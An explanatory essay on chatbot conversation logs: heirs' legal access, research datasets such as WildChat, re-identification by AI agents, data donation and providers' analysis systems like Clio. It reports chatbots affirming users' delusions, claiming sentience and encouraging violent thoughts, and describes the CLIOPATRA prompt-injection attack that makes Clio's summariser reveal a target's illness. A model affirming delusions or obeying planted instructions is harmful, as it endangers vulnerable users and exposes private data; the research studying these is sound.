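Relatives often want to read a dead person's chats to understand what happened. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they didn't have to ask OpenAI for them. They sued the company that August.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, Tuquero reports. It also argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). There are good reasons to keep a teenager's whole chat history out of public view, but sealing the transcripts leaves readers to choose between his family's excerpts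 and OpenAI's count, and neither shows what the rest of the conversations were like.

Other families have fewer chat records. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI in December, alleging that Soelberg was already mentally unstable when he encountered ChatGPT and that the chatbot fed his delusions about his mother (Fortune, 2025). Some of his chats were public, but they did not show him planning to kill anyone. The Blaze reported that OpenAI had declined to give the plaintiffs the full logs.

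Soelberg's own estate brought a separate federal case, and a judge let it proceed in April 2026 (Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025)). The estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman, list OpenAI's motion to dismiss as denied in full or in part. Either estate may have obtained more of the chats since then through discovery. But discovery starts only after a family has sued, and a family often needs the logs to decide whether to sue.

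The Raines had a practical advantage because they had their son's phone. OpenAI could consult the complete chat history in both disputes, and used it in its own defence in the Raine case. It is hard to see why a grieving family's access should depend on whether somebody knew a passcode.

### What the law gives an executor or an heir

Nearly every American state has adopted a version of a 2015 model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. Under this law, any choice the user made in a provider's tool for handling data after death, such as Google's Inactive Account Manager, takes priority. If there is none, the user's will or similar document applies, and after that the provider's terms of service. An executor can usually get a list of the dead person's messages, but can read the contents only if the user consented or a court orders it. The provider need not hand over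 anything the user had deleted.

Suppose Dana Whitlock dies in a crash without leaving instructions, and her brother Owen becomes her executor. He could probably learn when she used ChatGPT, but he would probably need a court order to learn that she had asked about blackouts. He might also have to act quickly, since OpenAI may close a free account after a year without use.

The dispute over the Stored Communications Act could change that. The model law's definition of protected "content" is largely based on the federal act. If ChatGPT falls outside both laws, Dana's chats might count as ordinary digital files, which an executor can generally obtain unless the user objected. Corley's finding could therefore help bereaved families while weakening protection for living users. State courts might disagree, because the model law has its own, broader definition of a computing service.

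Even where the federal act applies, it doesn't necessarily stop a provider from giving families a dead user's chats. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that executors can consent to disclosure on a dead user's behalf. This consent permits the provider to disclose but doesn't require it to. An estate could also argue that heirs inherit the user's ownership of the chats, but that gives them no more right to a copy than the user had.

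These rules help the user's representative but do not help the user's victims. Soelberg's estate could invoke them, but his mother's estate has no claim to his account and can claim only evidence in its lawsuit.

The GDPR does not protect dead people's data and lets each country make its own rules. Germany's rules favor heirs. In 2018 its Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case of a 15-year-old girl killed by a train in Berlin. Her parents wanted to read her Facebook messages to find out whether she had killed herself, and Facebook refused. The court held that her parents had inherited her contract with Facebook, as they would any other contract, and with it access to her account, even though her friends had written to her in confidence. Chatbot logs should be an easier case, because the user was not corresponding with another person.

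France is stricter. People there can leave directions for their data, but without them, heirs get mainly what they need to settle the estate. Italy lets relatives use a dead person's data rights for family reasons that deserve protection, unless the person forbade it.

### The dead, their relatives and the people they named

In most American states, a claim for invasion of privacy ends when the person dies. Ending the claim makes sense for compensation, since money can't make up for a dead person's embarrassment. But living people decide what to confide partly based on who might read it later. A teenager who has told only a chatbot that he is gay has reason to care whether his parents will get the log if he dies.

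Parents in the Raines' position have a strong claim to the log anyway, because they may be the only people able to find out whether a product contributed to their child's death. They may not need all of it, so a court could have an independent reviewer read the log and release only the conversations that bear on the death, leaving out a crush or a quarrel from the year before. Somebody would have to pay the reviewer, who would sometimes misjudge what mattered.

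Victims can get the evidence they need through discovery without publishing it, so publication needs a further reason. In the Tumbler Ridge case, that reason is the public's interest in knowing how a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people replied to someone who went on to kill eight. This interest justifies releasing the exchanges at issue in the lawsuits, including ones that embarrass OpenAI, but it hardly justifies releasing what Van Rootselaar may have written about a classmate's family or a relative's illness.

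The people she named have the weakest position, since they don't know what the log contains and have no lawyer in the case. Both sides could protect them in the December redaction talks, and Corley could order that the names and identifying details of uninvolved people be removed before the complete logs become public.

Providers could prevent some of these disputes by asking users, while they are alive, whether to delete their chats after death or give them to a named person. Most people would ignore the question, so the provider's default would apply to most chats. Automatic deletion would protect secrets like Dana's, but it would also allow a company to erase the record of a death that its product may have helped cause. Providers should at least keep the chats long enough for relatives to ask a court for them.

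## Public research datasets: WildChat and donated histories

Researchers who study how people use chatbots want thousands of conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) says the companies that hold these chats rarely share them, partly for competitive reasons. Some researchers therefore run a free chatbot and publish what people type into it. Others ask users to donate their histories, or scrape shared links.

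### Free GPT-4 in exchange for published chats

In April 2023, researchers from several universities and Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. One ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, which then cost ChatGPT users $20 a month. Anyone could use both for free and without an account if they agreed to let the researchers publish their chats. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting dataset.

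Users had to agree twice before they could type anything. On the first screen, they agreed that the researchers might collect prompts, replies and technical details about their device, use them for research and product development, publish them or share them with third parties, and keep them for as long as necessary. They then had to click "I agree that my data may be published or shared" in a pop-up.

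This agreement is much clearer than Grok's share button or OpenAI's "discoverable" checkbox, because nobody could reach the chatbot without clicking to accept terms that mentioned publication. But it covers only collection, use, sharing and retention, not withdrawal. Some users may also have had little choice. About 30% of the IP addresses were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. Some of these people could have tried GPT-4 in other ways, but a free site that required no account may have been the easiest.

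By May 2024, WildChat had just over a million conversations in 68 languages, from about 205,000 IP addresses. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, has 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). A version without toxic chats contains nearly 3.2 million of these conversations.

The number of users is an estimate, because one person may have several IP addresses and an office may share one. The newer data also contains huge spikes in daily conversations that don't look like ordinary chatting, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024.

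### How the datasets protect users

Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses. They list ten languages the software covers, so chats in other languages may have had less protection. They published each user's country and state, some browser information, and a hash of the IP address instead of the address itself. The hash hides the address only if the researchers mixed in a secret value, because a computer could otherwise hash all of the about 4.3 billion addresses of the older type and look for matches.

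The paper says it is "not feasible to trace any conversation back to an individual user". It also acknowledges that researchers could use the hashes and browser details to link one user's conversations. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If Dana Whitlock had used this chatbot, the dataset would have included her state, and the hash could have connected her question about blackouts to later questions that revealed her town.

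Ai2 first released WildChat under its own licence, ImpACT. WildChat-4.8M has an open licence, ODC-By, which lets anyone copy, adapt and pass on the data if they credit the source. Ai2's website has a search tool for the original dataset, so people can read strangers' chats without programming.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size as the original WildChat, with a million conversations from 210,000 IP addresses. Researchers at Berkeley and other universities collected it between April and August 2023 on a free website where people could chat with 25 models and compare them. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use, which mentioned the release of conversations. This is a weaker form of consent than WildChat's pop-up, since many people accept terms without reading them.

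LMSYS-Chat-1M protects users better in other ways. Where Zheng and colleagues detected personal details, they tried to remove the whole conversation rather than just the details. Each record has an ID for the conversation but not for the user, which makes it harder to connect one person's chats. The licence, as summarised in *Value Portrait* (2025), forbids recipients of the data to pass it on, try to identify anyone or infer sensitive facts about them. These rules deter honest researchers, but the publishers have no practical way to detect violations on a private computer.

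### AOL's search logs

The main precedent for these releases is the AOL case that OpenAI cited against The New York Times. In August 2006, AOL's research division published about 20 million searches that users had made over three months, intending to help academics. It replaced each user's name with a number, but used the same number for all of a person's searches, so anyone could read them in order.

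User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a nearby subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. The newspaper's reporters followed these clues to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had also searched for "numb fingers" and "60 single men". She told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends, so a stranger could easily have drawn the wrong conclusions about her health from her searches. AOL took the file down within days, but others had already copied it.

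Researchers are still using those copies. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues picked 40 AOL histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests, excluding people who had searched for their own names. They gave the histories to an AI agent with web access, which named ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public records, nearly 20 years after AOL tried to withdraw the data. The agent automated a task that had once taken two reporters. Because the researchers chose histories full of clues, the result doesn't mean that a quarter of AOL's users are identifiable.

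### Personal details in WildChat

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) checked how much personal information was left in WildChat after the filter. They took 5,000 English conversations, at most one from each hashed address, and had GPT-4 sort them by task, such as translation, code editing or story writing. They used a commercial Microsoft tool to find names, addresses and similar details, then had GPT-4 look for eleven sensitive topics that such a tool misses, including health, sex, money, relationships and job or visa applications.

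To test GPT-4's labels, the researchers read 20 conversations for each category and dropped any category with accuracy below 70%. The remaining labels were 89% accurate for tasks and 87% for topics.

The tool found personal details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People who need a letter translated usually paste in the whole letter, including the names of the sender and anyone it mentions. Programmers paste in files that contain an author's email address or a secret access key. One conversation contained a real passport number. The filter had missed many of these details because it relies on rules and works poorly on text in an unexpected format.

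More than 70% of the conversations contained at least one detected personal detail, but this figure overstates the danger. The tool counted the names of organisations and fictional characters, and it sometimes flagged computer code as a web address. Almost 15% of the conversations touched on a sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences. This is more worrying, because even a better name filter would not catch these topics.

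Mireshghallah and colleagues told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive examples before publishing. They also printed some of these examples in the paper, changing the names but apparently leaving much of the wording intact. This carries the same risk as journalists quoting shared chats.

The paper also raises a consent problem that filtering can't fix. Users may have thought they were talking to a tool, to OpenAI or to the researchers, and the data can't show which. Someone who clicked through two consent screens in April may not have been thinking about publication when typing about a divorce in June.

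### Identifying people with AI agents

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing direct identifiers. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used an AI agent to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, and in some cases to a single person. With only a few ordinary instructions, the agent searched the web for publications that matched the research described in each interview.

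Scientists are easy targets because they publish their work under their own names. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the test to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They couldn't be sure how many people they had missed, so they also wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had publicly identified themselves on Reddit. The best models identified the right person in 47% to 48% of these. Six of the model set-ups were right at least 89% of the time when they expressed high confidence, so an attacker could mostly trust those guesses and discard the others.

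Wen and Li then masked names and other specific terms in a sample of interviews that the models had been able to identify. At least one model still identified 85% of them. This suggests that masking does little to protect someone whose job or project is distinctive. The 85% figure doesn't apply to people in general, because the test started with people who were already findable and had websites about themselves.

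Chat logs are harder to work with than interviews. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company that already had some of a user's chats could recognise that user's later, anonymous ones. It compared the content and style of WildChat conversations, which typically contain about 45 words from the user. The method correctly matched at least one conversation for up to 10% of the users whose earlier chats it had, at a setting where it also wrongly matched 10% of the users whose earlier chats it didn't have. With equal numbers of users in the two groups, at least half of the people it matched would be wrongly identified.

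The matching method did much better with programmers, matching 50% to 75% of them in a separate dataset of coding chats, though that test had only about 30 known users. Software that rewrote the prompts to disguise their style made little difference. This kind of matching links chats to each other without supplying a name, but a name in one linked chat exposes the others too.

Ko and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify people from their chats. They gave it 30 privacy-relevant ChatGPT conversations from at most 12 people, with explicit identifiers masked. The agent correctly named one of these people, using clues about that person's location, role, research topic and career dates.

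About 95% of WildChat-4.8M users have only one conversation, so most are probably safe from this kind of attack. The risk is greatest for people who returned often and have a public presence, such as a staff page or a business. It will probably grow, because the published text stays the same while the tools improve. People who agreed to publication in 2023 could not have judged what an AI agent would do with the text three years later.

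### Data donation step by step

In data donation, users get a copy of their own records and give it to researchers, who analyse it without publishing it. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to have at least 100 ChatGPT conversations over at least 90 days. They donated 138,000 conversations, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. For a smaller study, *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), Ammari, Chen and colleagues used flyers to recruit 36 undergraduates at an American university and collected 1,631 of their chats.

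Participants first had to export their data, and Karnam and colleagues gave them instructions for requesting it under the GDPR's right of access. Half of the participants lived in the United States, where that right generally doesn't apply, so those participants relied on OpenAI offering exports to everyone. If OpenAI stopped doing so, this kind of research would be much harder outside Europe.

The second step is filtering, which is safest on the user's own device. Port, an open-source tool from Dutch researchers, opens the exported file in the participant's browser, extracts only the parts the study needs and shows them to the participant, who can delete rows before sending anything. For example, someone could donate three years of conversations about recipes and homework but leave out those about a divorce.

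The two ChatGPT studies handled identifying details differently. Karnam and colleagues left out the file with the participant's name, phone number and email address but collected the conversations, which can contain all three. Ammari and colleagues had students upload their full histories to a secure server, which removed identifying details before any researcher read them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a larger project that did the same with 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Automatic filtering on a server is easier for participants and gives researchers more complete histories. But participants have to send the unfiltered file first, and the software may miss the same details that WildChat's did.

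Karnam and colleagues explained the risks and asked participants for explicit consent. Participants were required to donate their conversations, for which they received $5, and could add uploaded files for $3 and two smaller items for $1 each. They donated about 460 conversations on average, so the required donation paid about one cent per conversation. Payments this small are unlikely to persuade a financially comfortable person to take a serious risk, but they could matter to someone who relies on websites that pay for research participation. Ammari and colleagues paid up to $20.

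Consent should also cover later studies, because researchers often reuse donations. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) added Claude, Grok and DeepSeek users to Karnam and colleagues' ChatGPT data, for a total of 613 people and 171,264 conversations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) also uses the donations from the four countries.

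Researchers must then store the data and control who sees it. Karnam and colleagues keep theirs on secure servers and promise not to share it with third parties. But they labelled the conversations with GPT-4o, which presumably meant sending the text back to OpenAI or to a company that hosts its models. European law doesn't count a contractor that follows the researchers' instructions as a third party, though participants might. Karnam and colleagues note that GPT-4o belongs to the model family participants had originally used. Amani and colleagues took more care in one experiment, excluding prompts with personal information before they sent 1,000 donated prompts to four companies' models.

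The GDPR lets researchers refuse to erase a participant's data, even after the participant withdraws consent, if erasing it would seriously impair the study. The consent form in Ammari and colleagues' study told students that they could not have a donated history deleted later. Researchers usually set such a rule because they no longer know whose history is whose. They could instead give each participant a random code and file the history under it, so that anyone who quoted the code could have the data erased.

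If researchers don't need people's past chats, they can avoid much of this by recording new ones. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes a chat window that researchers can place inside a survey. The window stores each transcript with the participant's ID, which makes it easy to find one person's data. Participants also know from the start that researchers will read what they type, so they are less likely to reveal something they will regret, though they may behave less naturally.

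On their ethics board's advice, Karnam and colleagues will delete the donated histories within three years of finishing the project. This protects participants but falls well short of the German Research Foundation's ten-year retention period. Once the histories are deleted, nobody will be able to check the results against them.

### Chat logs from people who report delusions

Consent is hardest to judge when a study examines the user's state of mind. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some volunteered through an online survey in which every question was optional. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people emotionally harmed by chatbots. With the individuals' consent, identifiers were removed from the nonprofit's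 logs before the researchers saw them.

The study would have been difficult to do without the logs. Earlier accounts relied on news reports, psychiatrists' notes or simulated users, while the logs show what the chatbots wrote. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages, and when users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. The sample can't show how common such conversations are, because the researchers looked for severe cases and excluded logs without signs of delusion.

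A person who believes a chatbot is conscious, or that somebody is watching them, may be unable to weigh the risks of donating thousands of messages. Most of these participants had at least recognised that something had gone wrong, which suggests they could view it with some detachment. But people can relapse, and someone who has recovered may later want the record deleted. Researchers could ask such participants for consent again some months after the donation, before using their logs.

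Family members supplied some of the logs, and at least one of the users had died by suicide. The relatives may have had excellent reasons, such as wanting to prevent another death, but their permission is not the same as the user's. The user may also have complained about the family in the chats, and the relative who hands over the log decides whether strangers will read those complaints.

Removing names is a weak protection here, because journalists had already written about some of the participants. The paper summarises three people's chats and quotes short phrases from them, which could let a reader connect a log with a news story. The researchers protected the rest of the material better by releasing their analysis tool and the labels it gave to each message, but not the messages.

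### Scraped links and how the methods compare

Researchers who scrape shared links don't contact the users whose conversations they collect. ShareChat is a de-identified collection of more than 140,000 conversations gathered this way. A successor on Hugging Face, *sharetrawl*, had 244,484 conversations from nine platforms in September 2026, about a third of them from ShareChat's list of links. Its maintainers update it weekly and keep toxic replies, partly because other public datasets are months out of date and often omit such replies. People who want access must agree not to redistribute the data and to delete any conversation that the maintainers say has been removed.

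| | Free chatbot (WildChat) | Data donation | Scraped share links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consented? | The user, on two screens | The donor, or sometimes a relative | Nobody was asked about research |
| To what? | Publication, research and product development | Research by a particular team | Letting others open a link |
| Can they withdraw? | Hard without an account, and copies remain | Sometimes, until the researchers anonymise the data; not in Ammari and colleagues' study | They can delete the link, but copies may remain |
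| Risk to people named in chats | Anyone can read what the filter missed | Few people read the chats, but full histories reveal more | Anyone with a copy can search it |
| Are the users typical? | Many work in technology or want anonymity | Paid volunteers, often heavy users | Chats that people chose to show someone |
| Can others check the results? | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if they accept the access terms |

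None of the methods includes getting consent from people whom users mention, such as Dana's brother Owen. Donation protects them best because far fewer people read the chats, but a leak of complete histories would be worse for them than a leak of single chats.

The samples also differ in ways that affect the findings. WildChat let people chat without registering, and its creators think this attracted users who wanted to write things they would avoid elsewhere. At least one of two automated filters flagged about 10% of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. Mireshghallah and colleagues say some people may have used the site to avoid an OpenAI ban. WildChat's users also knew that researchers would publish their chats, which may have made some of them more guarded. Donated histories mostly avoid this problem because people wrote them before they heard of the study. Donated conversations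 are also longer, averaging 6 exchanges in Karnam and colleagues' data, compared with 1.7 in WildChat-4.8M. But people with something to hide can decline to donate, and a minimum of 100 conversations excludes occasional users.

The main weakness of research on donated chats is that outsiders can't check the results. Amani and colleagues published their code with mock data, so others can see how the analysis works but not whether its findings are true. Universities could let approved outsiders rerun an analysis on a secure computer from which they can't copy the conversations, as statistical agencies do with tax and health records. That would cost money, but it seems better than choosing between publishing people's chats and asking readers to trust the researchers.

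Volunteers can also contribute to a public dataset one chat at a time. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser extension that collects people's conversations with open models. Users can withhold individual chats with a "do not share" button and can ask for everything they have contributed to be removed. But the terms warn that someone has very likely already saved an old version of any released dataset.

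### What an ethics board reviews

American universities have institutional review boards that must approve most research on people. Under the federal Common Rule, a board checks that researchers minimise risks, that the likely benefits justify those risks, and that researchers select participants fairly, obtain informed consent and protect confidentiality. It also looks for extra safeguards when participants are vulnerable to pressure, for instance because of a mental illness. The board for Ammari and colleagues' study required voluntary participation, informed consent, the removal of identifying details before researchers read anything, and reporting of aggregate results only.

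Research ethics rules exempt much research on existing public data, so a historian can read published letters without asking an ethics board. Boards protect people whom researchers contact or whose private, identifiable information they obtain. If anyone can already read the information, a study adds little risk in theory, and asking a million strangers for permission would be impossible.

The argument that data is "already public" applies poorly to leaked or carelessly shared chats, because researchers add to the harm when they collect scattered pages into one searchable file. The same dispute arose in 2008, when researchers published data from the Facebook profiles of a whole class of students at an unnamed college, which others quickly identified as Harvard. The information scholar Michael Zimmer argued that calling the data "already public" did not settle whether the students had agreed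 to this use of it.

Research on existing data can also include attempts to identify people. A review board approved the study by Ko and colleagues, treating it as research on existing data. To protect the people they found, the researchers published no names, identifying clues or search trails. Their work is a useful warning to anyone planning to release a dataset, but the ten AOL users they identified never agreed to be part of it.

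The Common Rule also protects only living people. When a family donates a dead user's log, the user doesn't count as a research subject, although relatives and friends named in it may. A review board can waive their consent if the risk is minimal and asking them is impracticable. In Europe, the GDPR still applies to personal data that is public, even if the research is exempt from ethics review.

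A board could still ask for more than the rules require. Before approving a study of scraped chats, it could check whether users knew that strangers could read their chats, forbid word-for-word quotation, and require the researchers to search for deleted links before publishing. But boards review studies rather than datasets, so a company or hobbyist who scrapes the links may never have to undergo a review.

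### Whether people would let researchers use their chats

The closest evidence is a survey by Tran and colleagues, in which American respondents were no more willing to share their ChatGPT history for research than for advertising. Notice and anonymisation made them only slightly more willing.

Yet hundreds of people have donated their complete histories for a few dollars. They may be unusual, or people may react differently to a real request from a named university than to a hypothetical paragraph about "sharing". People also often act against their stated views on privacy. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) combined 1,000 people's answers from five studies, including Tran and colleagues', and tested whether AI models could predict them. The best model got 40% right when given details such as a person's age, experience with chatbots and general attitude to privacy. That attitude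 was often not the best predictor, and people with a lot of chatbot experience were the hardest to predict.

Researchers therefore can't tell from someone's profile or a general poll whether that person would agree to donate. They could learn more by making real offers. A study could invite 1,000 chatbot users to donate their chats, give half of them a tool to remove chats on their own device, and report how many in each group accepted. That would show whether control over the data changes people's decisions, and how many people are missing from a dataset because they declined.

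## Providers' research on their own users' conversations

Chatbot companies already hold their users' chats, so they don't have to ask users to donate them. They study the chats with software that sorts and counts them, so researchers see totals instead of individual conversations. Anthropic has explained its method in the most detail. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups Claude chats by topic without staff having to read them. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

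### How Clio sorts chats

Suppose Dana Whitlock had asked Claude about her blackouts. Clio would first extract features of the chat, called "facets". Ordinary code can count the messages, but a small Claude model identifies the topic by answering a set question, such as what the user wanted overall. The model is instructed to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other proper nouns. It might summarise Dana's chat as "The user asked whether reporting blackouts could cost them their driving licence."

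Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, and summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into k groups. It starts with k central points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Dana's summary would probably end up in a group with others about illness and driving.

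Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each group that remains, a larger Claude model receives 50 summaries from inside it and 50 similar ones from outside, and writes a short name and a two-sentence description. Finally, a Claude model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5. Clio removes groups that score 1 or 2 and keeps those that score 3 or higher. A score of 3 means the details might narrow a person down to a few thousand people.

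Anthropic has not published the minimum group size. If it were 50 accounts, Clio would discard a group of 60 chats in which 12 school bus drivers used Claude to plan a strike. Even with a name as general as "Draft strike letters for school bus drivers", the group could let an employer guess who the drivers were. A much larger group could still fail the audit if its description named one small clinic whose patients had all asked about their treatment. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small, so the drivers' chats might still appear in a broader group about disputes at work.

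Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented chats in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the correct topic from a list of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. To test privacy, they ran the auditor on 5,000 real chats and on the summaries and group descriptions Clio produced from them. The auditor detected private information in about 10% of the raw chats, about 1.5% of the first summaries and none of the final group descriptions.

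The privacy result depends on the auditor, which was 98% accurate on 1,237 test descriptions. But the researchers made the bad examples by inserting fictional private details, such as names and addresses. An auditor that detects those may still miss someone who is recognisable from ordinary facts, as Dana is from her bus route.

Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for safety work, without the minimum group sizes or the audit. The company tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that a few authorised staff can trace this version's results to individual accounts. It helped Anthropic find networks of automated accounts producing spam. It also showed that the company's safety filters were wrongly flagging Dungeons & Dragons players and people who wanted help with their CVs.

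### OpenAI's and Microsoft's studies

OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), sorted messages into categories set in advance, such as writing and practical guidance. Software removed personal details from the messages and automated classifiers labelled them, so nobody on the team looked at the text. Fixed categories are less likely than Clio's free-form descriptions to expose private details in the results, but they can't identify uses of the chatbot that the researchers didn't anticipate.

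To compare people in different jobs, Chatterji and colleagues also linked a sample of users to publicly available data on employment and education. They used a "data clean room", a secure system that let them analyse the combined data without seeing any individual's records. Even so, someone who asks ChatGPT about a problem at work may not expect OpenAI to get their occupation from another source. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI instead linked conversations to information that users knew they were giving. It showed users a pop-up survey and compared heavy voice users' answers with automated labels of their conversations.

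At Microsoft, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed individual Copilot users over six months to see whether they learned to use the chatbot better. Software removed email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each user's identity with an anonymous ID. Individual users' habits barely changed. Copilot use as a whole shifted towards more complex tasks, mainly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. To find this, the researchers needed each user's chats linked together rather than a random sample of separate chats. Linked histories are riskier to hold than single chats, as the AOL case showed.

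| | Tamkin and colleagues | Chatterji and colleagues | Hicke and Tomlinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 1 million Claude chats from October 2024 | 1.5 million ChatGPT chats, according to OpenAI's summary | About 813,000 chats from 11,905 Copilot users in 2024 |
| Categories | Claude describes the groups that emerge | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance |
| Smallest group reported | Not disclosed | 100 users | More than 200 users |

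Automated labels can also be wrong. Hicke and Tomlinson checked theirs by labelling 300 public WildChat conversations themselves, judging whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. They agreed with each other on 62% of the conversations, and with the model's labels on 52% and 39%. The sample deliberately included many unusual cases, and they estimate that agreement with the model across all of WildChat would be 72% and 81%. They treat the results on task completion with caution.

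### What Anthropic found about harm to users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for chats that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

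About 0.076% of the chats, or roughly 1,100 in the sample, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, or that they were prophets. About one chat in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

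Outside researchers would struggle to measure anything this rare. At the same rate, the 138,000 conversations donated to Karnam and colleagues would contain only about 105 severe cases. Moore and colleagues studied delusional chats in much greater depth, but couldn't measure how common they are.

Sharma and colleagues also examined users' ratings and found that chats with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trains its chatbot to win approval may therefore be rewarding harmful conversations.

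The figures mostly measure the potential for harm, since a chat rarely shows what the user did afterwards. The researchers found signs in 0.048% of chats that a distorted belief had taken hold, and consider this a likely minimum. They also report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because the model could rate a chat "severe" when a person rated it "moderate" and still be within one level.

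### An attack on the summaries

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an outsider might use Clio's published summaries to learn what illness a particular person has. The attacker already knows the person's age, gender and at least one symptom. Suppose the minimum group size is 50 chats. The attacker plants 49 that mention those facts, so Clio publishes a description of the group only if the target's chat joins it. The planted chats also contain a prompt injection (text written to make a model follow the attacker's instructions) that makes the summarising model name the illness.

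The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed 1,000 WildChat conversations with invented medical chats and tried to identify the illness in 100 of the medical chats, one at a time. With Claude models running the system, their best attack identified 39% of the illnesses correctly. A model given only the target's age, gender and one symptom identified 22%, so Clio's summaries added 17 percentage points. With Qwen models running the system, the attack identified 81%.

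A more cautious version of the attack guessed only when a summary clearly matched the target and named an illness. With Claude models, it guessed in 17% of cases and was right every time, so an attacker could trust those guesses. Larger samples gave more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the success rate fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000.

The researchers gave Clio's auditor 163 descriptions that had revealed an illness, drawn from all four families of models they tested. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were common information.

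A real attack would be much harder. Suppose Anthropic drew 250,000 chats at random from 100 million. Each chat would have a one in 400 chance of selection, so the attacker would need to plant about 20,000 chats to get 49 into the sample. Even then, the target's chat would be missing from the sample 399 times out of 400. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so the attacker might need dozens.

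Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. The company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it published its own assessment, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*, which calls planting chats possible but "far out of proportion to the reward", partly because Anthropic reveals a study's dates only afterwards.

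Anthropic also hired a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from summaries it was about to publish. The team identified nobody in two weeks, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit doesn't rule out their attack. The objection is fair, because the team received finished summaries and so couldn't plant chats. Annamalai and colleagues also warn that outside researchers, or people they know, could use knowledge of a study's design to plant chats. A better audit would let a team plant chats before a trial run and target consenting volunteers.

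Differential privacy offers more formal protection. A system adds random noise so that including or removing one chat changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance called δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on URANIA, a differentially private system similar to Clio. With Claude models and ε = 25, 48% of the cautious attack's answers were right, down from 100% against Clio. Accuracy fell this much even though ε = 25 is a weak guarantee, since e^25 is about 72 billion. But the noise makes the summaries less useful, and URANIA's guarantee covers a single chat rather than everything a user has written.

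### The case for and against in-house research

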